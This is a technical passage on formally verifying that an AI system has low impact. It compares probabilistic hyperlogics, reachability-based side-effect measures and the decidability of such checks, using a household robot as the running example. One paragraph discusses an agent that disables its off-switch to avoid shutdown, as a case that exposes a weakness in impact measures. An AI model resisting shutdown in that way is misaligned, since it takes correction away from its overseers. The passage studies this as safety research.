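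One of Dimitrova and colleagues' examples concerns two robots in a warehouse. Whatever the second robot does, the first robot's chance of getting to its goal ahead of the other should vary by at most ε. The formula compares σ₁ and σ₂ only if the first robot makes the same moves under both:

∀π₁:σ₁. ∀π₂:σ₂. G(move_π₁ ↔ move_π₂).

This condition has to hold for every pair of runs from the same starting state, so the robot's moves can't depend on chance events during a run. If a designer used the same condition to say that the residents behave alike with and without the AI, it would describe only residents who follow a fixed timetable. A resident who goes to look when the cat makes a noise would fail the condition, and the low-impact requirement would then hold by default.

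Dimitrova and colleagues' "action cause" example has a more flexible condition. They ask whether a car that enters the opposite lane while another car is approaching thereby increases the probability of an accident. Let *b* be the action of entering the lane, *p* the fact that a car is approaching, and *e* the accident. The formula is

∃σ₁. ∃σ₂. (∀π₁:σ₁. ∀π₂:σ₂. G ¬(p_π₁ ∧ X b_π₁) ∧ ψ) ∧ P(F e_σ₁) < P(F e_σ₂),

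with

ψ = (same ∨ (p_π₂ ∧ X b_π₂)) W differ.

Labels record the action that led to a state, so X *b* means that the driver takes action *b* now. The part beginning with G means that σ₁ never enters the lane while a car is approaching. In ψ, "same" means that both drivers take the same action, and "differ" means that the two runs have different labels, ignoring those for actions. So ψ requires σ₂ to copy σ₁ until the runs differ in this sense, except where σ₂ enters the lane in front of an approaching car. The last part holds if accidents are more likely under σ₂. Both schedulers must be deterministic, because a driver who chose at random would act differently in two runs with the same history and so violate ψ.

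For low impact, let *b* stand for any action of the AI other than the noop, and let *p* always be true. Then σ₁ is inaction from the beginning, and the requirement is that no σ₂ raises the probability by more than ε:

∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. (∀π₁:σ₁. ∀π₂:σ₂. G ¬(X b_π₁) ∧ ψ) → P(F e_σ₂) − P(F e_σ₁) ≤ ε.

Here σ₂ ranges over every deterministic policy the AI could have. This is attractive because a proof would hold even for a neural network that nobody has managed to analyse, but the proof can succeed only if the AI's available actions are already harmless.

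The formula also attributes too many effects to the AI. Once the two situations differ, ψ imposes no further constraints, so σ₂ may overtake safely and then drive into a wall. In the car example, that crash would count as an effect of overtaking. In the house example, σ₂ may have a resident smash the vase once the robot has moved at all. If the world model allows residents to do that, every robot that moves fails. A designer can build the residents' behaviour into the model or require, as with the twins above, that residents act the same way in similar circumstances.

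Comparing schedulers avoids confusing correlation with cause. In HyperPCTL, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour define a cause as something whose presence makes its effect more probable than its absence does. They note that a falling barometer would then count as a cause of storms, since low air pressure produces both, and they add a condition to exclude such cases. In PHL, the scheduler determines whether the action is taken, and the situations up to that point are the same under σ₁ and σ₂, so no hidden factor can explain the difference.

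### Drawing runs at random

*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) defines HyperPCTL∗, a logic for Markov chains in which formulas can refer to randomly drawn runs by name. The logic has no quantifiers over schedulers, so the designer must fix the residents' behaviour beforehand. P^(π, π′)(φ) is the probability that two independently drawn runs π and π′ satisfy φ.

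The chain has only one initial state, so a designer who wants both worlds in it can let a coin toss at the first step decide between them. Wang and colleagues handle secret inputs similarly, with formulas of the form "if the secret is 0, the program finishes in time". Copying that form would understate impact, because an "if" statement about one world is true in every run of the other. With a fair coin, "if this is the action world, the vase breaks" has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.145 = 0.5725 on the short route, and the corresponding statement about the baseline has probability 0.55. The difference is 0.0225, half the true figure. HyperPCTL∗ allows division, so a designer can use conditional probabilities instead and get 0.045.

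Leaving those divisions out for readability, suppose π comes from the action world and π′ from the baseline world, and let "agree" mean that the vase is in the same condition in both at the end of the day. One can then write

P^π( P^π′(agree) ≥ q ) ≥ r,

which requires that at least a fraction *r* of action runs each agree with at least a fraction *q* of baseline runs. A run with an intact vase agrees with 90% of baseline runs. With q = 0.9, the fraction of action runs that qualify is therefore 0.90 on the long route and 0.855 on the short one, so r = 0.88 separates the two routes.

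With a fixed deadline and r = 1, setting q = 1 gives the all-pairs version, and replacing "≥ q" with "> 0" gives the some-match version. Intermediate values of q avoid the worst faults of both, but they still allow the robot to lock the cat out, because then every action run ends with an intact vase and qualifies.

HyperPCTL, like PCTL, does not allow one temporal operator directly inside another within a single P. A budget on the total number of deviations needs such nesting, because its formula has one nested W for each deviation allowed. PHL and HyperPCTL∗ can both express this budget.

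| Logic | Models | What a formula names | What two compared runs have in common | P inside P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL | Markov chains, MDPs | starting states, schedulers | only what the formula requires of their starting states | yes |
| PHL | MDPs | schedulers, runs | the starting state, if chance selects it | no |
| HyperPCTL∗ | Markov chains | random runs | everything up to the state from which the formula draws them | yes |

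After that point, all three logics make the chance events of the two runs independent.

### Expected deviation

Probabilities of marked outcomes don't register how large an effect is. Dobe, Wilke and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Rewards*, added an operator for expected reward to HyperPCTL. Each state carries one or more non-negative numbers, which could stand for litres of spilled water or the number of broken vases. Write Eₛ(t) for the expected number in the state that a run from *s* reaches after *t* steps. (Dobe and colleagues use the letter R, which stands for reachability here.) A limit on the extra damage is then

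∀s. ∀s′. (act_s ∧ base_s′) → Eₛ(t) − Eₛ′(t) ≤ ε.

This limits a difference between two averages, whereas the expected deviation is the average of d(sₜ, s′ₜ) over pairs of runs. The difference can be much smaller. For the move between shelves it is 0, although 18% of independent pairs disagree about the vase. Dobe and colleagues' rewards can't express the expected deviation directly, because each reward is defined on a single run and a deviation depends on two.

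Ordinary HyperPCTL can express it whenever *d* takes finitely many values, by adding up each value times its probability:

Σᵥ v · P(F⁼ᵗ (d = v)) ≤ ε,

where "d = v" is a condition on the labels of both runs. For a thermostat that shows whole degrees from 0 to 31, the sum has 31 terms. The P mentions two runs, so this is the expected deviation between independent runs, and the baseline again has a positive deviation from itself.

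The expected value of a reward that accumulates until some event is undefined in this logic unless the event is certain to happen. For example, "the expected damage until the robot returns to its charger" has no value if there is any chance that the robot gets stuck, and the whole requirement may then be neither true nor false. A fixed time limit avoids the problem.

### What an agent could still do

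Relative reachability and attainable utility compare what the agent could still achieve from two states. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of *x* from *s* as

R(s, x) = max over policies τ of E[ γᴺ ],

where N is the number of steps that τ takes to reach *x* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, they show that R(s, x) is simply the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches *x*. That case fits HyperPCTL.

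Take a single target *x* and require that the AI not reduce its reachability by more than ε, so that R(s′, x) − R(s, x) ≤ ε. In HyperPCTL this becomes

∀τ′. ∃τ. ∀s(τ). ∀s′(τ′). pair_s,s′ → P(F x_s′) − P(F x_s) ≤ ε.

Here "pair" selects the states to compare, for instance the results of acting and of idling in the same situation. The formula holds if, for every plan for pursuing *x* from the baseline state *s*′, some plan from the actual state *s* does almost as well. This is equivalent to comparing the two maxima. If the formula holds and τ′ is the best plan from *s*′, then some plan from *s* does at most ε worse than τ′. Conversely, if the best plan from *s* does at most ε worse than the best from *s*′, it also does at most ε worse than any other plan from *s*′.

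The switch from ∀τ′ to ∃τ is a quantifier alternation, and changing either quantifier to match the other would break the requirement. With ∀τ in place of ∃τ, the requirement would fail whenever the agent could sit still and never reach *x*. With ∃τ′ in place of ∀τ′, it would always hold, since τ′ could be a plan that sits still. HyperPCTL also requires quantifying over τ before introducing *s*, but this order doesn't affect the requirement, because for a single target the same memoryless plan is best from every state.

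The full measure averages the losses over all targets. Each target needs its own τ′ and τ, so the six-state room needs twelve scheduler variables, still with one quantifier alternation. The measure counts a gain as zero loss, which calls for a maximum, but HyperPCTL's arithmetic has only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One way to avoid the maximum is to require the net loss over every non-empty set of targets to be at most 6ε, which takes 63 inequalities. Each scheduler also needs its own copy of the room, and twelve copies have 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combined states.

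It is better to check relative reachability with precomputed values. R depends only on the world model, so a verifier can calculate all 36 values for the room in advance, using the recursive equation from Krakovna and colleagues, and attach them to the states as labels. The formula then no longer needs the alternation. The labels also let us express the requirement that a large loss of reachability has probability at most 0.01. The formula with schedulers can't express this, because HyperPCTL doesn't allow a scheduler quantifier inside P.

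The auxiliary reward functions that define attainable utility can be random and still prevent side effects, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found in *Conservative Agency*. For each auxiliary function *r*, let V(s, τ) be the discounted reward that the policy τ collects from *s*. The change in attainable utility is the absolute difference between the best such values from *s* and *s*′. A limit on it has to work in both directions:

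∀τ′. ∀ρ. ∃τ. ∃ρ′. (V(s′, τ′) − V(s, τ) ≤ ε) ∧ (V(s, ρ) − V(s′, ρ′) ≤ ε).

The pair τ′ and τ checks that the agent has not lost ability, and the pair ρ and ρ′ checks that it has not gained any. A single alternation is enough for both checks. Dobe and colleagues' logic has no discounting, but a designer can imitate it by making the model stop with probability 1 − γ after every step. The expected reward up to the stop then equals the discounted value, which is always defined because the model is certain to stop eventually.

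Turner and colleagues count gains as impact because an agent that expects to be switched off can hide in the factory, which increases what it could achieve. Their off-switch example also shows a weakness in comparing best follow-ups. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch at one of its first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once gives a value of 250. Idling for one step gives 249, because the best plan from there disables the switch at the second step. The measured impact is therefore 1, although the real choice is between staying on and being shut down. The remedy, as for other delayed effects, is to have the agent idle for several steps in both futures before it follows the best plan. In the formula, this means restricting all four schedulers to the noop for those steps.

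In a critique on the Alignment Forum, Schimpf and Fluri object that agents using these measures must learn the values by exploring, so they may cause harm before the penalty works. A verifier that computes the values from a world model avoids this problem. They also object that relative reachability assumes the agent can observe the whole state, and this objection still applies to the verifier. The maximum over schedulers includes plans that depend on where the cat is hiding, even if the robot can't see it, so R may count options the robot doesn't have.

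### Comparisons that these logics can't make

None of the three logics can require two runs to share their chance events unless those events are part of the state. A formula also can't express what the baseline would have done on this particular occasion. In HyperPCTL∗, for example, P^π(P^π′(φ) ≥ q) draws a fresh baseline run π′ for each action run π, so a cat's jump in π doesn't make it more likely to jump in π′. All three logics lack a quantifier over couplings, which could express that *some* pairing of the runs keeps the disagreement below ε.

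PHL allows a partial workaround. Its semantics places copies of an MDP side by side and randomly picks one starting state for all of them. A designer can therefore list the day's chance events in the starting state, including every jump of the cat and every slip of the robot's arm, and make everything after that deterministic. Both runs then use the same list, so they share their noise.

But 30 yes-or-no events give 2³⁰ possible lists. Schedulers can also read the state, so a formula that begins with ∀σ covers residents who know in advance when the cat will jump. A proof that covers these residents also covers ordinary ones, but the requirement may fail only because of foresight that no real resident has.

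In HyperPCTL the starting states have no probabilities. A formula can require *s* and *s*′ to contain the same list, but the limit must then hold for every list, including those in which the robot's arm slips. It makes more sense for the list to contain only the cat's behaviour. The resulting requirement is like Carelli and Finkbeiner's, except that it doesn't allow for a small fraction of exceptions.

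If a designer is willing to specify which chance events the two worlds share, the simplest solution is to build one model that contains both rooms and a single cat. The shared-noise requirement is then P≤ε(F(broken ≠ broken′)), where broken′ refers to the baseline room. This is an ordinary PCTL formula, so existing tools can check it.

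## When is checking impossible in principle?

Existing tools can check a PCTL formula on any finite model, but for many formulas that compare schedulers, no tool can work in every case. A problem is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers every instance in finitely many steps. Here, an instance is a finite world model and a formula. Undecidability rules out a single method for all instances, but a verifier may still be able to check a particular robot. How hard it is to check low impact depends mainly on what the designer leaves unspecified.

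### Policy, baseline and people all fixed

If the designer fixes the AI's policy, the baseline and the residents' behaviour, only chance remains and the model is a Markov chain. Checking a HyperPCTL formula is then decidable. For a formula with *n* state variables, the algorithm of Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour forms every combination of *n* states and, starting with the innermost subformulas, marks each combination with the subformulas that hold there. It finds probabilities such as P(F broken) by solving a system of linear equations. A state's value is 1 if the vase is broken there, 0 if the vase can never break from there, and otherwise the average of the next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities.

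For a given formula, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with *n*, the number of state variables in the formula. Modelling the six-state room once under the policy and once under the baseline gives a chain of 12 states. Checking a formula that compares *s* with *s*′ then involves 144 pairs, and checking one with four state variables involves 20,736 combinations.

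Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that checking HyperPCTL formulas is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof uses a chain with two states, neither of which leads to the other. If one state stands for "true" and the other for "false", quantifying over states is the same as quantifying over truth values, so a HyperPCTL checker could decide whether any quantified Boolean formula is true. This hardly matters for low-impact requirements, which rarely need more than a few quantifiers.

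The requirement that the chain be finite matters more. A policy that depends on everything that has happened so far can produce an infinite chain even from a finite model. Limiting the policy's memory keeps the chain finite but multiplies its size by the number of possible memory contents, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for an AI with 1,000 bits of memory.

### People's choices left open

Suppose the designer leaves the residents' behaviour open and wants the requirement to hold under every scheduler. If the formula places one limit on one probability, the verifier only needs to consider the worst scheduler. There is always a worst scheduler that is memoryless and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. A finite model has finitely many such schedulers, so the verifier can in principle try them all.

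This shortcut fails once a formula also relates runs to each other. Dimitrova and colleagues prove PHL undecidable by showing that a program able to check every PHL formula could also determine, for every probabilistic Büchi automaton, whether it accepts any sequence at all, which no program can do. Such an automaton has finitely many states, some marked as accepting, and reads an infinite sequence of letters. Each letter, together with the current state, determines the probabilities of the next state. The automaton accepts a sequence if it has a positive probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often.

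The proof translates this question into PHL:

1. Turn the automaton into an MDP whose actions are the letters. Chance picks the next state with the automaton's own probabilities, and each state carries the last letter as a label.
2. A scheduler for this MDP chooses the letters one by one. It has an unfair advantage, because it can choose each letter after seeing which state chance has picked, whereas the automaton's input is fixed beforehand.
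3. To remove the advantage, require that all runs under the scheduler have the same letters. A scheduler that reacts to chance would produce different letters in different runs. The schedulers that remain are "blind" and follow one fixed sequence.
4. Require also that the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often be above 0. Some scheduler meets both conditions if and only if the automaton accepts some sequence.

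The condition in step 3 compares runs with each other, which PCTL can't do.

A low-impact requirement begins with ∀σ, while the formula in this proof begins with ∃σ. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore give another version with two schedulers. One writes out the letters in a part of the model that has no randomness, and the other runs the automaton and has to match those letters in every pair of runs. The negation of this formula begins with ∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. and has the same form as the low-impact formulas in PHL, so an algorithm that could check all formulas of that form would also decide the original formula.

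For low impact, blind schedulers represent residents who follow a fixed timetable. The problem is undecidable even with such simple residents and an event as ordinary as a vase breaking once. The argument uses the related fact that, for automata that read finite words, no algorithm can always determine whether some word has a probability above ½ of ending in an accepting state. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) also relies on this fact.

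Let the letters be the residents' moves, and make the automaton's state part of the house in the action world. Add a move that ends the word. It breaks the vase if the automaton is in an accepting state, and otherwise puts the vase safely away for good. In the baseline world, the vase can't break. Then some timetable lets the AI raise the chance of a broken vase by more than ½ if and only if the automaton has a word of the kind described. (For a smaller limit ε, let chance switch on the whole mechanism with probability 2ε.)

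Timetables are hard to search because whoever writes one knows only the probability of each state the house could be in, and a longer timetable may always lead to a combination of probabilities that no shorter one produces.

Ábrahám and colleagues use the same automata to prove HyperPCTL undecidable on MDPs. The problem is undecidable because a formula can place several limits on the same scheduler. The state variables can't be the cause, since they take only finitely many values in a finite model. For example, "under every scheduler, the probability is either below 0.5 or above 0.5" holds only if no scheduler gives exactly 0.5, and finding the highest and lowest probabilities across schedulers doesn't settle that.

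### Residents without memory

Both logics become decidable if their formulas range only over memoryless deterministic schedulers. A resident with two choices in each of six states has 2⁶ = 64 such schedulers. According to Ábrahám and colleagues, checking a HyperPCTL formula with a single ∀σ is then coNP-complete in the number of states. A violation is quick to confirm once the scheduler that causes it is known, but finding that scheduler may require searching through exponentially many.

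Their program uses Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints, for this search. On a laptop, checking a 24-state model of an attack that infers a secret key from a program's running time took 6 seconds, and checking a 112-state version took 43 minutes. The slowest test, which searched for a way to imitate a six-sided die by tossing a coin, took almost 17 hours with only 20 states.

The restriction excludes much ordinary behaviour. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, one of which leads to a goal while the other changes nothing. In the house, a resident might decide each morning whether to adopt the cat, until they do. A memoryless deterministic resident adopts it on the first morning or never, so the probability of adoption is 1 or 0. Randomness alone doesn't help, because a resident who adopts the cat with probability 0.01 each morning will eventually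 do so with probability 1. To get a probability of 0.5, the resident has to toss a coin once and remember the result.

If a requirement begins with ∀σ, a violation found with a memoryless resident is a real violation. A proof that covers only memoryless residents is much weaker, because real people remember yesterday's accident and behave differently today. To cover them, the designer has to add whatever they remember to the state. If σ ranges over the AI's own policies, restricting it to memoryless ones likewise excludes any agent that keeps notes.

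Restricting the check to memoryless deterministic schedulers sometimes leaves the answer unchanged. Gerlach and colleagues study a method for simulating a fair coin with biased bits. It draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. The probability of a 0 can be anything between 0.59 and 0.61 and can change from bit to bit, so modelling this properly takes schedulers with both memory and randomness. They show that memoryless deterministic schedulers still give the same answer for this property, which is that the two results are equally likely to within 0.1 but not exactly. A designer who wants to rely on the restriction needs a similar argument for the requirement being checked.

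Letting schedulers use memory can even make the verifier's task easier. Suppose the verifier must decide whether some scheduler makes two probabilities equal. If one scheduler makes the first probability larger than the second and another makes it smaller, a suitable random mixture of the two schedulers makes the probabilities equal. Such mixing isn't allowed when schedulers must be memoryless and deterministic, and Gerlach and colleagues find that checking several kinds of equality is then strongly NP-hard.

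A designer can allow schedulers *b* memory states, a middle ground between no memory and unlimited memory. Dimitrova and colleagues show that PHL is decidable for deterministic schedulers with any fixed *b*, since there are only finitely many schedulers to try. Their number grows quickly with *b*. With two choices in each of six states, there are about 17 million schedulers for *b* = 2 and 10¹⁴ for *b* = 3. No algorithm can calculate a large enough *b* for every model and formula, because trying every scheduler up to that size would then decide the general problem, which is undecidable.

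### Proving and refuting by separate methods

Dimitrova and colleagues also offer two procedures that allow unlimited memory but don't always give an answer. Both apply to requirements of the form "for all schedulers, if their runs satisfy a safety condition on *n* runs side by side, then a weighted sum of probabilities stays within a limit". The PHL formulas for low impact fit this form.

The proving procedure puts *n* copies of the model side by side and deletes every choice that would violate the condition. It then lets one combined scheduler make the choices in all the copies and uses linear programming to find the largest value the weighted sum can reach. If this value is within the limit, the requirement holds. If not, the result is inconclusive, because a combined scheduler can use what happens in one copy to make choices in another, which separate schedulers can't do.

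Suppose the robot takes the vase out of a cupboard, where it would have stayed under the baseline. With probability 0.10, the cat is waiting behind one of two doors, with left and right equally likely. A resident opens one door. If the cat is behind it, a vase outside the cupboard breaks. The condition requires the residents to make the same moves in both worlds.

Separate schedulers can satisfy this only with a fixed timetable, so the resident picks the cat's door half the time and the AI raises the risk by 0.05. A combined scheduler can use the cat's location in the action world to open that door in both worlds, which raises the risk by 0.10. With ε = 0.05 the requirement holds, but the procedure can't prove it. The procedure's running time is polynomial in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

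The refuting procedure looks for a violation among deterministic schedulers with a fixed amount of memory. One program constructs schedulers that satisfy the condition, and another calculates the resulting probabilities. If the probabilities are within the limit, the procedure excludes those schedulers and tries others.

Dimitrova and colleagues tested the refuting procedure on their warehouse requirement, with the robots on a grid and ε = 0.25. With two robots, it found a violation on every grid after five to seven attempts, and the largest model, with 625 states, took just under three minutes. With three robots and only 36 states, it took nine attempts and more than nine minutes. On the ninth attempt, constructing the schedulers took 460 seconds and calculating the probabilities took 0.6 seconds.

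A verifier can run both procedures in turn, allowing more memory each time. For some requirements this will go on forever, because if one or the other always gave an answer eventually, running both would decide a problem that has been proved undecidable.

### Comparing everything an observer could see

HyperPCTL becomes decidable once the policy, the baseline and the people are fixed, because its formulas compare the probabilities of chosen events. Total variation distance also covers events that nobody thought to name, which makes a limit on it undecidable again when it is measured over whole runs.

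The difficulty comes from hidden states. This distance compares only the protected variables, so a designer using it sees the same intact vase whether the cat is asleep or about to jump. Computer scientists model this with a labelled Markov chain, or hidden Markov model, in which an observer sees a label at each step but not the state behind it.

Testing whether the distance is exactly 0 is easy. There are exponentially many possible observations of a given length, but the probability of each comes from multiplying a vector by one matrix per label. The vectors belong to a space of limited dimension, so a few of them determine all the rest. As Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, explain, a chain with *n* states needs at most 2*n* test vectors, which is 24 for the twelve-state chain. A verifier can therefore check quickly whether an AI makes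 no observable difference at all. A positive limit is a different matter:

| Question about the distance | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 0? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Is it 1? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Is it greater than ε? | undecidable | PP-complete |
| Is it at least ε? | open in 2018 | PP-complete |
| What is it, to many digits? | #P-hard | #P-hard |

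The requirement "at most ε" fails when the distance is greater than ε, so it belongs to the undecidable row. Kiefer proves this with the automata that read finite words. The proof compares two chains that each output random letters and stop with probability ½ before each letter. The plain chain ends its output with "+" or "∗", each with probability ½. The automaton chain runs the automaton on the letters as it outputs them, and ends with "+" if the automaton is in an accepting state and "−" if it isn't. The observer sees the letters and the final sign, but not the automaton's state.

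For any word *w*, the automaton chain is more likely than the plain chain to output *w*+ if and only if the automaton accepts *w* with probability above ½. If the automaton accepts no word with probability above ½, the event that best separates the two chains is that the final sign is "+" or "∗", and the gap between its probabilities in the two chains is easy to calculate. If it does accept such a word *w*, removing *w*+ from the event makes the gap larger. The distance between the chains therefore exceeds the calculated gap exactly when such a word exists, and no algorithm can always determine whether one does.

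Neither chain contains an open choice, but finding the best event may mean deciding separately, for infinitely many words, whether to include each one. Chen and Kiefer give a small example in which the best event depends on whether one letter has appeared at least as often as another. No finite automaton can keep track of this, so no temporal formula in the logics described earlier can express the event. The distance in their example is √2/4, or about 0.354, which is irrational even though every probability in the chains is rational.

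The case of distance 1 shows that the measure is poorly suited to endless runs. Chen and Kiefer point out that when the distance is 1, an observer of one run can almost surely tell which chain produced it. Suppose a robot changes the probability that a lamp is lit each evening from 0.50 to 0.51, independently of other evenings. The distance is 0.01 after one evening, about 0.025 after ten and about 0.68 after 10,000. Over an endless run it is 1, because the long-run share of lit evenings reveals whether the robot made the change. The measure therefore gives a slight but permanent change the same distance as a drastic one, such as burning the house down.

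Algorithms can approximate the distance as closely as one likes, which makes undecidability less of an obstacle here. Chen and Kiefer calculate a lower bound from what an observer could tell after *k* steps, and an upper bound from how much of the two chains' probability already matches permanently. Both bounds approach the true distance as *k* grows. A verifier that knows the distance to within 0.001 can accept every AI whose estimate is at most ε − 0.001 without accepting any that break the limit, but it may reject some that are just inside it.

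The amount of computation is the bigger problem. Kiefer shows that calculating the distance to many digits is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. If runs are certain to end, the calculation needs only polynomial memory, but it may still take exponential time. When Kiefer wrote, it was not known whether polynomial memory is also enough for endless runs, or how hard it is to approximate the distance when each label reveals the next state, as it would if a designer protected every variable.

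### What a deadline changes

If the model stops after a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many observable runs, so it becomes decidable whether the total variation distance stays within a limit. Kiefer proves that this problem is PP-complete. PP contains problems that amount to deciding whether at least half of a huge number of possibilities pass some test, and researchers believe it is considerably harder than NP.

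Sampling takes much less computation if a small error is acceptable. The verifier draws random runs from both worlds, calculates how likely each run's observation is in each world, and counts the runs whose observation is more likely in the other world. The estimated distance is 1 minus the sum of the two worlds' shares of such runs. By Kiefer's formula, about 166,000 runs from each world are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however large the model is. Without a deadline, the runs needed for such an estimate may be exponentially long.

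A deadline also makes the problem decidable when people's choices are open, because residents can then have only finitely many experiences to react to. If residents follow a timetable with two possible moves per step, there are 1,024 timetables for ten steps and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Residents who react to everything they have seen are harder to check, because a scheduler needs a choice for each history, and the six-state room can have up to 60 million histories of ten states. If residents may also choose at random, every choice becomes an unknown probability, and the requirement becomes a set of polynomial inequalities. Algorithms exist for these, but they would be impractically slow with so many unknowns.

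The designer also has to choose the deadline carefully, because an AI can satisfy a limit that covers 100 days by arranging for the vase to fall on day 101.

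## Which versions can be checked quickly?

A verifier can quickly check a low-impact requirement that only compares the probabilities of chosen events, even when the model leaves people's choices open and lets them depend on everything that has happened. That combination makes the full logics undecidable. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gave the algorithm, which Gerlach and colleagues extended in April 2026. Neither paper discusses low impact, so applying the algorithm to it is new. The main drawback is that the check lets people behave differently in the action world and the baseline world, so it can count people's choices as effects of the AI.

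### Comparing numbers instead of runs

Write P_s,σ(F T) for the probability that a run from state *s* under scheduler σ ever reaches T, a set of states that serves as the target. A relational reachability requirement limits a weighted sum of such probabilities. Each probability can have its own starting state, scheduler and target, and weights can be negative. For the vase, the weights are 1 and −1:

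∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. P_act,σ₁(F broken) − P_base,σ₂(F broken) ≤ ε.

Here act and base are the starting states of the two worlds. The AI's policy is already part of the model, so σ₁ and σ₂ determine only what people do.

HyperPCTL can express this too, but its semantics uses self-composition. Relational reachability doesn't require self-composition, because the first probability depends only on the action world and the second only on the baseline world. If each world has a million states, this means two calculations on a million states each instead of one calculation on a trillion pairs of states.

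Self-composition is necessary when one event involves two runs. Gerlach and colleagues give the example of requiring both runs to visit a certain state at exactly the same time steps. The shared-noise comparison also involves both runs in one event. Relational reachability can't express this comparison, so moving the vase between the two shelves scores 0 under it.

The designer can express a limit at every time step up to a deadline by adding a clock to the state, so that "the vase is broken at step 37" becomes a target like any other. With a clock that runs from 0 to 100, the six-state room has at most 606 states. A requirement that starts with "for all schedulers" and joins 100 limits with "and" is equivalent to 100 separate requirements, so the verifier can check them one by one.

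### The algorithm

Suppose the model doesn't specify what a visitor to the house does. If the visitor plays with the cat, the cat breaks the vase with probability 0.05. If the visitor ignores the cat, the probability is 0.10, as before. On the short route the robot still breaks an intact vase with probability 0.05, so the total probability that the vase breaks is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975 if the visitor plays with the cat and 0.145 otherwise.

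The algorithm has four steps.

1. List every combination of a starting state and a scheduler that occurs in the requirement. Here there are two, (act, σ₁) and (base, σ₂).
2. For each combination, extend the state with a record of which targets the run has visited so far.
3. Turn probabilities into rewards. When a run first reaches a target, it collects a reward equal to that target's weight, which is 1 for a broken vase in the action world and −1 in the baseline world. The expected total reward is then that combination's share of the weighted sum. Find the largest and smallest values that any scheduler can give it.
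4. Add up the largest values, add up the smallest values, and compare the two totals with the limit.

For the short route, the action world contributes between 0.0975 and 0.145, and the baseline world between −0.10 and −0.05. The sum therefore lies between −0.0025 and 0.095. The requirement holds if ε is at least 0.095. A limit on the absolute difference gives the same answer here, because the risk can fall by at most 0.0025.

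Step 3 is a standard problem for MDPs. Linear programming solves it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the extended model, and some memoryless deterministic scheduler for that model is optimal. Tools usually approximate the answer by value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate for each state and improves it repeatedly.

Step 4 can add the separate results because σ₁ and σ₂ are chosen independently, so both can be worst-case choices at once. Adding separate maximums is no longer valid when two probabilities share both a starting state and a scheduler. Suppose the visitor shuts the cat in with either the vase or a lamp, and the cat breaks that object with probability 0.10. Maximising the two risks separately and adding them gives 0.20, which is impossible because the visitor can only choose one object. The algorithm puts both targets in one combination, gives each a reward of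 1, and finds the correct maximum of 0.10.

The record in step 2 prevents double counting. A robot might block a doorway, clear it, and block it again, but "the robot ever blocks the doorway" should count only once. The record can double the number of states for each target. For lasting damage such as a broken vase, the state already shows whether it has happened, so the model hardly needs to grow.

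### When people differ between the two worlds

The score of 0.095 exaggerates the robot's effect because 0.05 of it comes from the visitor, who is indifferent in the short-route case and playful in the baseline case. Doing nothing scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 for the same reason, so even an idle robot fails if the designer sets ε to 0.04. The exaggeration grows as the model gives people more freedom. If the visitor could also smash the vase or lock it away, every robot would score 1.

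The check is at least cautious. A robot that passes raises the risk by at most ε with any visitor who behaves the same way in both worlds, because the check covers those visitors too.

The obvious repair is to use one scheduler variable for both worlds but, as with HyperPCTL, that doesn't make people behave alike:

∀σ. P_act,σ(F broken) − P_base,σ(F broken) ≤ ε.

Gerlach and colleagues prove that if schedulers have memory, the formula with one scheduler variable has exactly the same violations as the formula with two. Given any two schedulers σ₁ and σ₂, a third can use its memory of the run's first state to follow σ₁ for the rest of the run if that state is act, and σ₂ if it is base. This single scheduler gives the same two probabilities as the original pair.

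They illustrate this with a small model that has two starting states. The only choice that matters comes at the first state. A memoryless scheduler always makes the same choice there, so it reaches the target with the same probability from both starting states. A scheduler with memory can take one action if the run began at the first state and another if it arrived from elsewhere. Ábrahám and colleagues mention a variant of HyperPCTL with "local" schedulers, in which each quantified state has its own scheduler. When we compare probabilities from different starting states, schedulers with memory are in effect always local.

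People react to robots, so some difference between the worlds is legitimate. But the check doesn't distinguish a visitor who leaves the cat alone because the robot is in the way from one who does so for no reason.

A better repair is to have the visitor choose before the two worlds separate. The designer builds a model with one starting state, in which the visitor first decides whether to play with the cat. A fair coin then determines whether the run continues in the action world or the baseline world. Each world now occurs only half the time, so the weights have to be 2 and −2:

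∀σ. 2·P_start,σ(F broken_act) − 2·P_start,σ(F broken_base) ≤ ε.

Both probabilities have the same starting state and the same scheduler, so the algorithm maximises the whole difference at once. A playful visitor gives a difference of 0.0975 − 0.05 = 0.0475, and an indifferent one gives 0.145 − 0.10 = 0.045. The playful visitor is the worst case because the robot is more likely to find an intact vase to break. Inaction scores 0. The model has about twice as many states as a model of one world, whereas self-composition would have squared the number.

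Gerlach and colleagues use a similar coin toss to join several models into one. They toss the coin before any scheduler has made a choice, which has the opposite effect of keeping the schedulers independent.

The repair works only for choices made before the coin toss. If the visitor decides every hour whether to play with the cat, later decisions can depend on which world the run is in. The visitor could announce a whole plan at the start, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Or the designer can run the two rooms side by side and apply each decision to both, but that brings back the squared number of states and lets the visitor in one room react to what happens in the other. The quick version therefore suits people who make a few broad decisions, such as whether to go out for the day.

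Another option is to compare the worst case with the worst case:

∀σ₁. ∃σ₂. P_act,σ₁(F broken) − P_base,σ₂(F broken) ≤ ε.

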